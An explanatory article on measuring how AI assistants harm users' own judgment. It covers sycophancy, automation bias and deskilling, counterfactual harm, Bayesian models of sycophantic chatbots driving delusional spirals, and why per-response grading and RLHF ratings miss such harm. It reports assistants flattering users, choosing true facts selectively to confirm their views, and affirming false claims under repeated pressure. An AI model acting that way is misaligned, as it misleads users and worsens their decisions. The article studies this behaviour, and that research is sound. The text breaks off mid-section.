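# How to measure the harm an AI assistant does to its user's own judgment

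## What does it mean for an assistant to harm its user's judgment?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. Most safety evaluations of these programs score single responses to prompts that researchers wrote (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*). These scores don't measure how the responses affect the person who reads them. An assistant causes user-side harm when using it makes the user's beliefs, confidence, skill or decisions worse, whether or not any single answer was faulty.

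Suppose a woman is leaning towards leaving her salaried job to open a shop. She has savings she badly wants to keep, and she discusses the plan with an assistant over several evenings. It tells her, truthfully and kindly, that her years in the trade are an advantage, that many owners are glad they made the move, and that her savings would cover the first months' rent. She resigns and signs a five-year lease. If she hadn't used the assistant, she would have called a friend whose shop had closed, heard how slowly the customers came, and tried a weekend stall before giving up her salary. She has made a worse decision than she would have without the assistant, even though a reviewer checking the transcript line by line would find nothing to correct.

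Sometimes the fault is easier to see than in the shop conversation, because a reviewer can point to a single line. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model called Terra gave conditional advice about a job offer until the user lost patience and demanded a definite answer. The model then wrote, "Turn down this offer."

### From the answer to the outcome

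The harm begins when the assistant's response changes what the user believes, how sure she is, how much effort she puts into checking, or what she can do unaided. That change then affects a decision she makes, perhaps weeks later, and so affects the outcome.

An ordinary output error, such as a wrong figure for shop rents, is at the start of this chain. Anyone with the right figure can spot it without knowing who read it. Whether it does damage depends on the later links. If the woman checks the rent with an agent and discards the wrong figure, the error's only effect is a phone call. So an error is not enough for user-side harm, and the shop case suggests that it is not necessary either.

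Ibrahim and colleagues make the same distinction for manipulation, since a rater can find manipulative language in a response without knowing whether it affected anyone. They propose measuring people's perceptions, beliefs and feelings, their actions during and after the interaction, and the quality of what the person and model produce together. Harm is also harder to measure when it appears late. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of human-like AI, attributes the harm of an agreeing assistant to a pattern of accommodation across many defensible responses, and notes that the damage typically does not show at the moment of interaction.

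### Sycophancy, automation bias, deskilling and belief change

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists very different ways researchers have measured it: agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their existing politics, and failure to question how they framed a request for advice. Some of these have no correct answer to score against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting what they said.

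The most usable definition for the shop case comes from Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a response sycophantic only if three conditions hold:

- the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image;
- the response moves towards that cue;
- the move costs something in factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, expression of uncertainty, needed correction or coverage of alternatives.

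Under this rule, warmth alone is not sycophancy, and neither is agreement that the evidence supports. A response can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. Here the woman's leaning is the cue, the assistant moves towards it by giving encouraging facts, and she loses by not hearing the alternatives (the weekend stall, the extra year in the job). Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items so far. The rule also applies only to text, so two annotators could agree that the assistant was sycophantic without knowing whether the woman would have resigned anyway.

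Sycophancy is something the assistant does, and its first effect on the user is to change her confidence. *Situating Vulnerability* explains that because the system seems to have authority, users treat its agreement as evidence, much like a second opinion. The woman hears her own view repeated by what she takes to be an independent adviser, so she becomes more confident without learning anything about whether the shop will survive.

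Automation bias is a fault in the user's effort. The user follows an automated system's wrong advice, or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on risks from general-purpose AI, cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. In the shop case, the woman would show automation bias if she did not read the lease herself because the assistant had raised no concern about it.

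Deskilling is a loss of a person's unaided ability caused by working with an assistant. The same review cites a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If the woman lets the assistant do every cash-flow forecast for two years, she may lose the ability to do one, and the loss could go unnoticed until she has to judge a forecast alone.

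Belief change is a difference between what someone believes before and after a conversation. Unlike "automation bias", the term is neutral. She may come to believe, mistakenly, that most new shops last ten years, or she may learn what a shop lease commits her to.

These changes can occur together or separately. A test of how well users perform without the assistant would miss a rise in unfounded certainty, and a questionnaire about their beliefs would not show that they had lost a skill.

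### Harm as a comparison

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. Applying this account to an assistant means comparing the decision a user makes with the assistant to the one the same user would make without it.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, turn this into a formula for systems that shorten the list of answers from which a human expert must choose. In simplified form, let R be 1 when the person's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The harm in a single case is then

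max(0, R alone − R with the system)

and it equals 1 only when the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the system. Someone who would have been wrong anyway cannot be harmed on this measure, even if the system leaves her twice as sure of her mistake.

Nobody observes both terms, because the woman either had those conversations or did not. People who use assistants differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. *Heads or Tails*, a study of life decisions by the economist Steven Levitt (2016), shows how large this problem can be. Levitt set up a website where people who could not make up their minds could get advice from a coin toss. It collected 22,511 usable tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job. People who went on to make a change were happier two months later than people who had not, but they were also younger, poorer, less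 educated and less often married. When Levitt counted only the changes that the coin had brought about, the two-month gain in happiness across all questions was close to zero.

Assigning people by coin flip can separate cause from coincidence because, before the flip, the people who will get heads are on average just like those who will get tails. To test an assistant, researchers randomly assign people either to use it or to join the no-AI control, a group that makes the same decisions without it. Any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the assistant.

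This yields an average, which can conceal a good deal of harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer correctly alone, and 70 of a comparable 100 do so with an assistant. The totals would be the same whether the assistant corrected ten people and misled nobody, or corrected all forty who would have been wrong and misled thirty who would have been right. Straitouri and colleagues show that, for the systems they study, finding the exact number harmed requires an assumption that no experiment can verify, about how each person would have answered under other conditions. With a weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, they get only a range.

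Whether an assistant harms judgment also depends on what it is compared with. A no-AI control shows whether people do better or worse with the assistant, but not whether its agreement is the cause, since the assistant also supplies facts, arguments and fluent prose. To isolate agreement, researchers compare two assistants that differ in little else. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared an agreeing assistant with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone and format, and two of them added an assistant that challenges the user. An assistant may well leave people with better judgment than they would have without AI, but worse than they would have with a franker version of the same assistant.

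With three or more options, counting who is harmed in each pair can produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) demonstrates this with three tuberculosis treatments, where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. The paper proposes scoring each option by its expected result and ranking the scores, which can never produce a circle. Experiments that report an average for each group already work this way, but the average doesn't show which individuals were worse off.

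Reading such experiments requires two statistical terms. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

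### Three standards for a worse judgment

Even a perfect experiment needs some way of telling which of two decisions is worse. Where a question has a right answer, the standard is accuracy, which is the cleanest standard because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Nobody can mark the woman's answer to "Should I open the shop?" right or wrong, but an evaluator can test her on the factual parts of the question, such as how many months the savings will last and what share of such shops close within three years. Medical researchers test patients' knowledge in this way when they evaluate decision aids, which are leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, stress that the test should consist of factual questions, since patients can feel well informed without knowing the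 facts.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the things they call 80 per cent likely will happen. Levitt's coin-tossers, who estimated beforehand how likely they were to make their change, were poorly calibrated. Among those who said 100 per cent, only about 80 per cent had made the change two months later if the coin agreed with them, and fewer than half if it did not. Measuring calibration can detect a harm that measuring accuracy misses, in which the user gives the same wrong answer as before but is now certain of it. But it takes many judgments to measure, so it is little use for a single case like that of the woman and the shop. People can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to predict the outcome, as someone is who answers "50 per cent" to every toss of a fair coin.

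When a choice has no right answer, we can only judge it by the person's own values. Sepucha and colleagues call a medical decision good when the patient is informed and the treatment fits what matters most to her. To measure the fit, researchers ask about her goals, record what she chose, and work out how well the choice serves those goals. They leave out how things turned out, arguing that a decision under uncertainty is a bet and should be judged by its odds. If a woman wanted above all to protect her savings but risked them on opening a shop, the choice was a poor fit for her goals even if the shop thrives.

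This standard is less reliable when the adviser can influence the values themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, distinguishes three ways in which an assistant can leave a person worse placed to run her own life: her beliefs become inaccurate, her value judgments stop being authentically hers, or her actions no longer match her values. If several evenings of encouragement have persuaded the woman that independence matters more than savings, her answers to a questionnaire afterwards will show an excellent fit with her values. Asking about her goals before the conversation helps, but it does not settle whether she was talked out of her values or thought them through.

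Asking whether she later regrets the decision makes her the judge, but people also regret sound decisions. The usual measure, the Decision Regret Scale, converts people's agreement with five statements, such as "It was the right decision", into a score from 0 to 100. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* says that regret arises whenever a better alternative is easy to imagine, and that people tend to recall regretted actions in the short term and regretted inaction in the long term. A survey one month after the resignation could therefore give the opposite result from one ten years after it.

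Measures of regret and of fit with values can also give different results. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review of 209 randomised trials, found that people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). Their regret was practically the same as that of people without one, at 1.23 points lower on the 100-point scale (interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher). An evaluation that measured only regret would have missed the benefit, and could miss a harm in the same way.

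None of these standards treats a changed mind as a harm in itself. Sharma and colleagues say the same about changes in behaviour, deference and skill. In their example, a traveller who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill and is no less in charge of her life. Some of the trials that Sepucha and colleagues reviewed reported only that a decision aid had changed which treatment people chose, which doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse. Even the resignation is not evidence of harm by itself. In Levitt's experiment, quitting a job made undecided people considerably happier six months later, although the estimate is imprecise and the volunteers were mostly followers of Levitt's popular work.

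An assistant can harm a user's judgment without changing her mind. The woman was leaning towards the shop before the conversations and still was when she resigned, so a survey before and after them might have recorded no change in her view. The harm was that she didn't ring her friend, which would have changed her view. Only a comparison with people who never had the conversations could reveal that harm.

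## How can true answers leave a user more wrong?

The assistant in the shop case told the woman nothing false, and she still made a worse decision. Choosing which true facts to mention can change a belief a lot. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected true facts.

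### Three true facts out of ten

Suppose ten considerations bear on whether the shop will survive, five for and five against, all independent of one another. Each favourable one doubles the odds of survival and each unfavourable one halves them. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1.) The woman starts at 50%. If she hears all ten, the doublings and halvings cancel and she stays there:

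1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, which is 50%.

If the assistant mentions only three of the favourable ones, her odds become

1 × 2³ = 8, which is 8/9, or about 89%.

Every statement was true and her arithmetic was correct. Her mistake was to treat the three facts as if the assistant had picked them at random. If it had picked three of the ten that way, all three would have been favourable only one time in twelve.

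If she knows how the assistant chooses its facts, she should compare how likely she was to hear these three if the shop will survive with how likely she was to hear them if it won't. Suppose each of the ten considerations turns out favourable with probability 2/3 for a shop that will survive and 1/3 for one that won't, which makes each favourable one worth a factor of 2. An assistant that always names three favourable considerations, picked at random from those that exist, can find three for 99.7% of the shops that will survive and 70% of those that won't. Hearing them should therefore multiply her odds that the shop will survive by only 1.42, raising the probability from 50% to 59%.

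Another assistant might always list every favourable consideration. If it lists three, she can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, so her odds are 2³/2⁷, a probability of about 6%. The same three true sentences can justify a probability of 89%, 59% or 6%, depending on how the assistant picked them, and a grader who sees only the sentences can't tell which probability is right.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models listeners who allow for a speaker's "hidden agenda". *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the paper's model, a vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and so gets close to the truth even when the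 speaker only wants to persuade. But she learns more slowly from a cooperative speaker than a credulous listener does, though the credulous listener is easily misled by a speaker who only wants to persuade.

A message can mislead with facts through how it presents them as well as which ones it selects. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for such messages, draws on older experiments in which the order of arguments or the precision of a number changed how people interpreted them. The models below cover only selection.

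### A source that samples from the user's own hypothesis

The assistant knew which facts to favour because the woman had told it which way she was leaning. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what this does to someone who reasons perfectly. She has seen some initial data d₀ and holds a belief p(h | d₀) in each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h*, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with new data d₁, and she updates by Bayes' rule:

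p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

An honest source ignores h* and draws every reply from the true process. After n replies, the logarithm of her belief in h is, apart from a constant,

log p(h | d₀) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h)

The first term never changes, while the sum grows with every reply. For large n, the sum is close to n times the average of log p(d | h) over the data the world produces. That average is highest for the hypothesis whose predictions best match the world. So if the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering, her belief in it approaches 1.

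A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | h*) instead, which is what the data would look like if she were right. She doesn't know this and updates exactly as before. To get her average belief afterwards, we weight each possible result by the chance that she states a given h* and receives a given d₁:

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₕ′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × Σₕ* p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

The sum in the denominator and the sum on the right are the same sum with different letters, so they cancel. This leaves p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), summed over every possible d₁. Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, the total is p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. The same argument applies to each later round.

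Suppose people are 70% sure that the shop will survive, and keep the 2/3 and 1/3 from before. In 17 cases out of 30, the chatbot gives them a favourable fact and their confidence rises to 82%. In the other 13, it gives them an unfavourable fact and their confidence falls to 54%. Across all 30 cases, their confidence still averages 70%.

Individuals do not stay at 70%, though. Replies drawn from h* look just as they would if h* were true, so each person's belief converges on h* for the same reason that the honest source's user converges on the truth. Out of 100 people who start 70% sure that the shop will survive, about 70 end up certain that it will and about 30 certain that it will fail, whatever the facts are. The split is the same whether they keep their first hypothesis or state a new one each round. If the shop is going to fail, an honest source would have brought all 100 to that conclusion.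 An evaluation that recorded only the group's average belief would find no effect, even though everyone had become certain and, in this case, most were wrong.

The average stays at 70% because of an odd assumption that people voice each hypothesis in proportion to their belief in it. If all 100 people instead said what they thought most likely, they would all say "survive" and end up certain of it, and the average would rise to 100%. The derivation also doesn't require the replies to be true. A chatbot that draws its data from a mistaken hypothesis may well describe things that never happened. To find out whether true replies alone can cause this harm, we need the experiment that Batista and Griffiths ran alongside the mathematics.

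### The number-rule experiment

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the task in 1960. He showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule the numbers followed. They mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". The true rule was "increasing numbers", so these sequences fitted it too, and people kept their wrong guess.

In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule was "all three numbers must be even". The 557 participants all began with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an AI model, GPT-5.1, gave them a new sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the model.

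| Version | How the model chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had said | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the participant's hypothesis (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but orders to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
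| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's hypothesis (8-10-12) | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction about sequences | 5.9% |

A sequence like 8-10-12 is a true example of the rule "even numbers", but it misleads by making the narrower rule "even numbers going up by two" seem more likely. Suppose the numbers run up to 100. Then 125,000 sequences consist of three even numbers, and only 48 of them go up by two each time. If the model were picking at random from the sequences that obey the rule, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under the narrower rule as under "even numbers". A participant who believes the picks are random is therefore right to become surer of the narrower rule.

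As this account predicts, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group, but fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group. About 70% of the random group never found the rule either, but they had at least learned that their first idea was wrong.

Some of these comparisons are much firmer than others. The gap in discovery between the default and random groups is 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0. Batista and Griffiths also predicted a gap between the confirming and disconfirming groups, but the one they found is small enough to be due to chance. They also report that the default model was statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but for discovery their test counted any difference under 11.9 points as equivalence, and both groups' discovery rates were themselves below 11.9%.

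People who used the agreeable model, which was instructed to praise them but not to select evidence, were no worse at finding the rule than people who used the default model. This fits *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which one-sided facts made people more certain and validation made them enjoy the conversation more.

Participants also dropped out unevenly. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the most confused people left, random sequences would look more useful than they were, but dropout on this scale cannot explain the results. Even if a sixth of the random group left and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still be about 25%. If everyone without a final rating had kept their confidence unchanged, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points.

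A harder problem is that the default model's sequences may not all have obeyed the rule. Batista and Griffiths instructed the confirming and disconfirming models to follow it and wrote the random list to fit it, but they gave the default model no such instruction. Their discussion describes the default model as selecting valid examples, but the paper doesn't report how many were valid. If the model sometimes offered an invalid example such as 3-5-7, it was misinforming people, and the group's low discovery rate is weak evidence about the effect of selected truths. The confirming group provides better evidence because its model was instructed to follow the rule, and its discovery rate was still 21 points below the random group's.

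The experiment compared ways of choosing evidence. It also had no control condition without AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better thinking about 2-4-6 on their own.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

Three rounds of a number game are a long way from the cases that worry people most, in which users come out of very long conversations convinced of something outlandish. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 of these, according to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their model concerns a single fact H, which is either 0 or 1. In their example, 0 means that vaccines are dangerous and 1 that they are safe, and the truth is 1. Each round of conversation has four steps:

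1. The user states an opinion about H, choosing it with probability equal to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws k pieces of data that bear on H.
3. The chatbot reports one of them, truly or falsely.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Sycophancy is the probability π that the chatbot gives whichever reply most raises the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the reply is true. Otherwise, it picks one of its data points at random and reports it accurately. It is not designed to promote any particular opinion. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's belief in the falsehood rises over time. The spiral is catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within T rounds.

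Chandra and colleagues set k to 2 and T to 100, started the user at 50% confidence, and made each data point favour the truth with probability 3/5. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. With these settings, each report shifts a trusting user's odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the side it supports. She reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once reports for it outnumber reports against it by twelve.

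With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever falling twelve reports behind is only (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. The simulated rate of delusion was significantly above the impartial chatbot's rate even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. A chatbot that always flatters (π = 1) passes on nothing about the world, so the user is equally likely to end up at either extreme, depending on which opinion she happened to voice early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50-round conversations and found that 44.5% of trusting users became deluded at π = 0.8.

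To test whether the chatbot's lying causes the harm, Chandra and colleagues simulated another that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also deluded some users, but significantly fewer at every level of π above zero. Random errors don't follow the user's beliefs, so they tend to cancel out instead of reinforcing one another.

Real assistants are hard to place on this scale. Chandra and colleagues put them at roughly 50% to 70%, citing measurements by Fanous and others. Batista and Griffiths cite the same work for a rate of 58.2%, but add that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the reply that would most strengthen its user's belief, so the simulated rates don't predict how many people will be deluded.

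### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Stopping the chatbot from lying reduced spiralling in simulations by Chandra and colleagues but did not eliminate it. Their "factual" sycophant could report only true data but still picked the item that best supported the user. The rate of spiralling rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot needs only one of its two data points to support her claim, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When she says they are safe, the chance is 84%. If her belief in the truth is at 50%, then 60% of the reports she hears favour the truth, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But if her belief drops below about 29%, which can happen after just three misleading reports at the start, she voices the falsehood so often that most of the true facts she hears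 support it, and the conversation then tends to move her further from the truth.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that Chandra and colleagues explain such transitions only heuristically. For the trusting user, at least, the settings are simple enough to solve as a random walk. With π = 1 and no limit on conversation length, about 15% of users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood with the truthful sycophant, compared with 0.8% with the impartial chatbot.

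Even the 15% figure makes the remedy look better than it is, because it assumes that the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. With ten, the chatbot could find a true fact that favours the falsehood 99.4% of the time, making it nearly as dangerous as one that can invent facts. An assistant with a search engine has far more than ten facts to choose from on most contested questions.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both π and H after each reply. If the replies keep agreeing with her, she concludes that π is high and discounts them. The warning makes catastrophic spirals far rarer, but they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. They decline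 from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to spot.

Combining the remedies does not remove the effect either. With an informed user and a truthful chatbot, the rate rises with π and is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2. The truthful sycophant is more dangerous to this user than the lying one. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. They compare the user to a judge in the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, who knows exactly how a prosecutor selects evidence and still convicts more often because of that selection.

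These effects on the informed user are real but small. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the paper's chart of spiral rates runs up to 0.6 for trusting users and only to 0.015 for informed ones. The informed rates are low because someone whose model of her source is correct is also well calibrated, so when she reaches 99% confidence she is wrong about one time in a hundred. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over the values of π that she considers possible, therefore cannot exceed about 1%. Konigsberg's informed users stayed below 0.2% over 50 rounds. Chandra and colleagues answer by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is fair if one counts only the excess over the impartial chatbot, which also deludes a few people by bad luck.

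The warning's main drawback for the informed user is that she learns less. When π is high, she rightly stops trusting the replies and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the delusion but doesn't get an answer.

This also casts doubt on Konigsberg's main finding. He added a friend who talks to the user for ten rounds after her time with the chatbot. At π = 0.8, the friends of trusting users ended up on average 9.8 points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial, and the friends of informed users 9.4 points less. Konigsberg concludes that informed users pass on a hidden bias almost as large as the one they avoided. But these figures are averages. If half the users in a group are certain of the truth and half are certain of the falsehood, their friends will end up, on average, exactly as confident in the truth as the friends of undecided users, so the informed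 users may have had little to pass on.

### Do people reason like the users in these models?

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist spiralling, so they argue that it should be no surprise when real people spiral too. This doesn't follow for the trusting user, who is ideal only in her arithmetic. She starts with a false belief about where the replies come from, keeps going for a hundred rounds and hears from nobody else, whereas the woman with the shop could have rung her friend. A man who ignores everything a chatbot tells him reasons far worse than the trusting user does, but he can't spiral. The model does establish that spiralling requires neither stupidity nor wishful thinking, but it doesn't show how common spiralling is among people who have friends and newspapers and may stop sooner.

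Evidence also suggests that people are less trusting than this user. According to *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), people seek to learn from competent, well-meaning advisers and ignore manipulative ones. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which an ideal Bayesian model best describes how people adjust for advisers' competence and intentions. It also cites newer work on a gap in people's vigilance that speakers can exploit.

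This kind of vigilance depends on suspecting a motive, however, and agreement seldom makes people suspect one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Even suspicion is not always enough. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat logs show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

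The closest test of the trusting user is a laboratory experiment without a chatbot. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants in Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Everyone had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting. A control group saw the same numbers plus a stand-in for each hidden one, 70 if it was below 100 and 130 if it was above.

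In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The rule meant that the two missing numbers had to be low, so the best estimate was 110, while the visible numbers alone average 130. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 among participants who had to work out the missing numbers themselves.

That 120 combines results from quite different people. Across three versions of the experiment, with 224 participants, about a third reasoned more or less correctly. Another 51 ignored the hidden numbers completely, much as the trusting user would, and the rest did neither. A simulation with only trusting users or only informed ones will therefore get the size of the harm wrong.

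Telling Enke's participants the right answer after each round did not reduce the error, but a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut it by about half. The usual warning about sycophancy differs from that reminder because it describes the assistant's tendencies without pointing to any missing fact. The participants also knew exactly how the source decided what to leave out, an advantage no chatbot user has.

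## Why do response grades and user ratings miss the harm?

Someone who grades an assistant usually sees only one prompt, one answer and some marking instructions, which is even less than the user sees. Per-response grading scores each answer separately, and nobody observes what the user does later. The score may come from a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid) or from a second language model acting as judge. Alternatively, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

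Developers also train assistants on such grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption is that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

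1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

so an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. If the grades miss a harm, training on them does nothing to prevent it and may encourage it.

### One answer, two users

Whatever form it takes, the grade is a function g(x, y) of a prompt and an answer. The quantity we want is an effect. Let Qᵢ(A) be the quality of the decision that user i makes after using assistant A, and Qᵢ(B) its quality after using assistant B, where B can also stand for having no assistant. Over n users, the average effect of A compared with B is

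(1/n) Σ [Qᵢ(A) − Qᵢ(B)]

This formula contains a user, an alternative and a later decision, and g(x, y) contains none of them.

The ten considerations about the shop were five for and five against, and each doubles or halves the odds that it survives. Someone who knew all ten would put the chance at 50%. Suppose it makes sense to keep the job if the chance is below 10%, to try a weekend stall if it is between 10% and 90%, and to sign the lease if it is above 90%. A man who has so far heard only the five drawbacks asks an assistant, "What are the advantages of opening a shop?" The woman, who has already thought of two of the advantages, asks the same question. The assistant gives both of them the other three advantages, all of them true.

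| | Before asking | After the three advantages | After all ten considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 3%, keeps his job | 20%, tries a stall | 50%, tries a stall |
| The woman | 80%, tries a stall | 97%, signs the lease | 50%, tries a stall |

The stall is the right decision on the full evidence, so the answer improves his decision and worsens hers. If a good decision counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the effect compared with no answer is +1 for him and −1 for her. The grade is the same for both because the text is the same. Under a strict rubric, the answer might lose marks for the missing drawbacks, but it would lose the same number in both cases.

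The effect also depends on what the response is compared with. Compared with saying nothing, listing the three advantages has an average effect of zero on these two people. Compared with listing all ten considerations, the average effect is −0.5, because the man does equally well either way and the woman does worse with only the three advantages.

Most safety tests leave out the user by design. Ibrahim and colleagues object that standard sets of prompts assume a single "universal" user, but real users differ in expertise, technical knowledge and state of mind. Models also adapt their answers to what they infer about the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that whether a model refuses a dangerous request depends on who the user appears to be, and that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A grader with a fixed set of prompts may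 never see the answer that a particular user would get.

To measure the harm, we need to compare what the same person would go on to do after each of two answers, but a rater who picks the better answer compares only the texts. Counting users' decisions doesn't give us that comparison either. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post whose title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees", cites a survey published in October 2026 by South Korea's health ministry and a research institute. Of 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. That figure includes some people who would have made the same decision anyway and some who were probably right to make it.

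### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The woman talked to her assistant over several evenings, but a grade for one answer covers only a few minutes of that. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of behaviour that a single-answer test will miss. Compositional behaviour looks benign in each response but does damage when repeated. Emergent behaviour appears only after several turns. Their example is a model expressing emotions or talking about its relationship with the user, which happens disproportionately later in conversations.

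Grading every turn can catch emergent behaviour if the test conversation is long enough, but it can still miss compositional behaviour. Suppose each reply adds an unwarranted 10% to the woman's odds. One such reply moves her from 50% to 52%, a slant that few graders would notice. Thirty of them multiply her odds by about 17 (1.1³⁰) and move her from 50% to 95%. If each reply earns nearly full marks on its own, the average grade will be just as high and won't reveal the shift.

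Pressure from the user can also bring out faults that a single question does not. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model affirmed the statement in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Even with the worst model, a grader who saw one random response would have found nothing wrong about seven times in eight.

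### Ratings given before the outcome

A user's rating at least comes from the person the answer affects. But if she rates the conversation as it ends, she can only go by how she expects things to turn out, and the assistant has just been shaping those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated marketplace to test what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such ratings.

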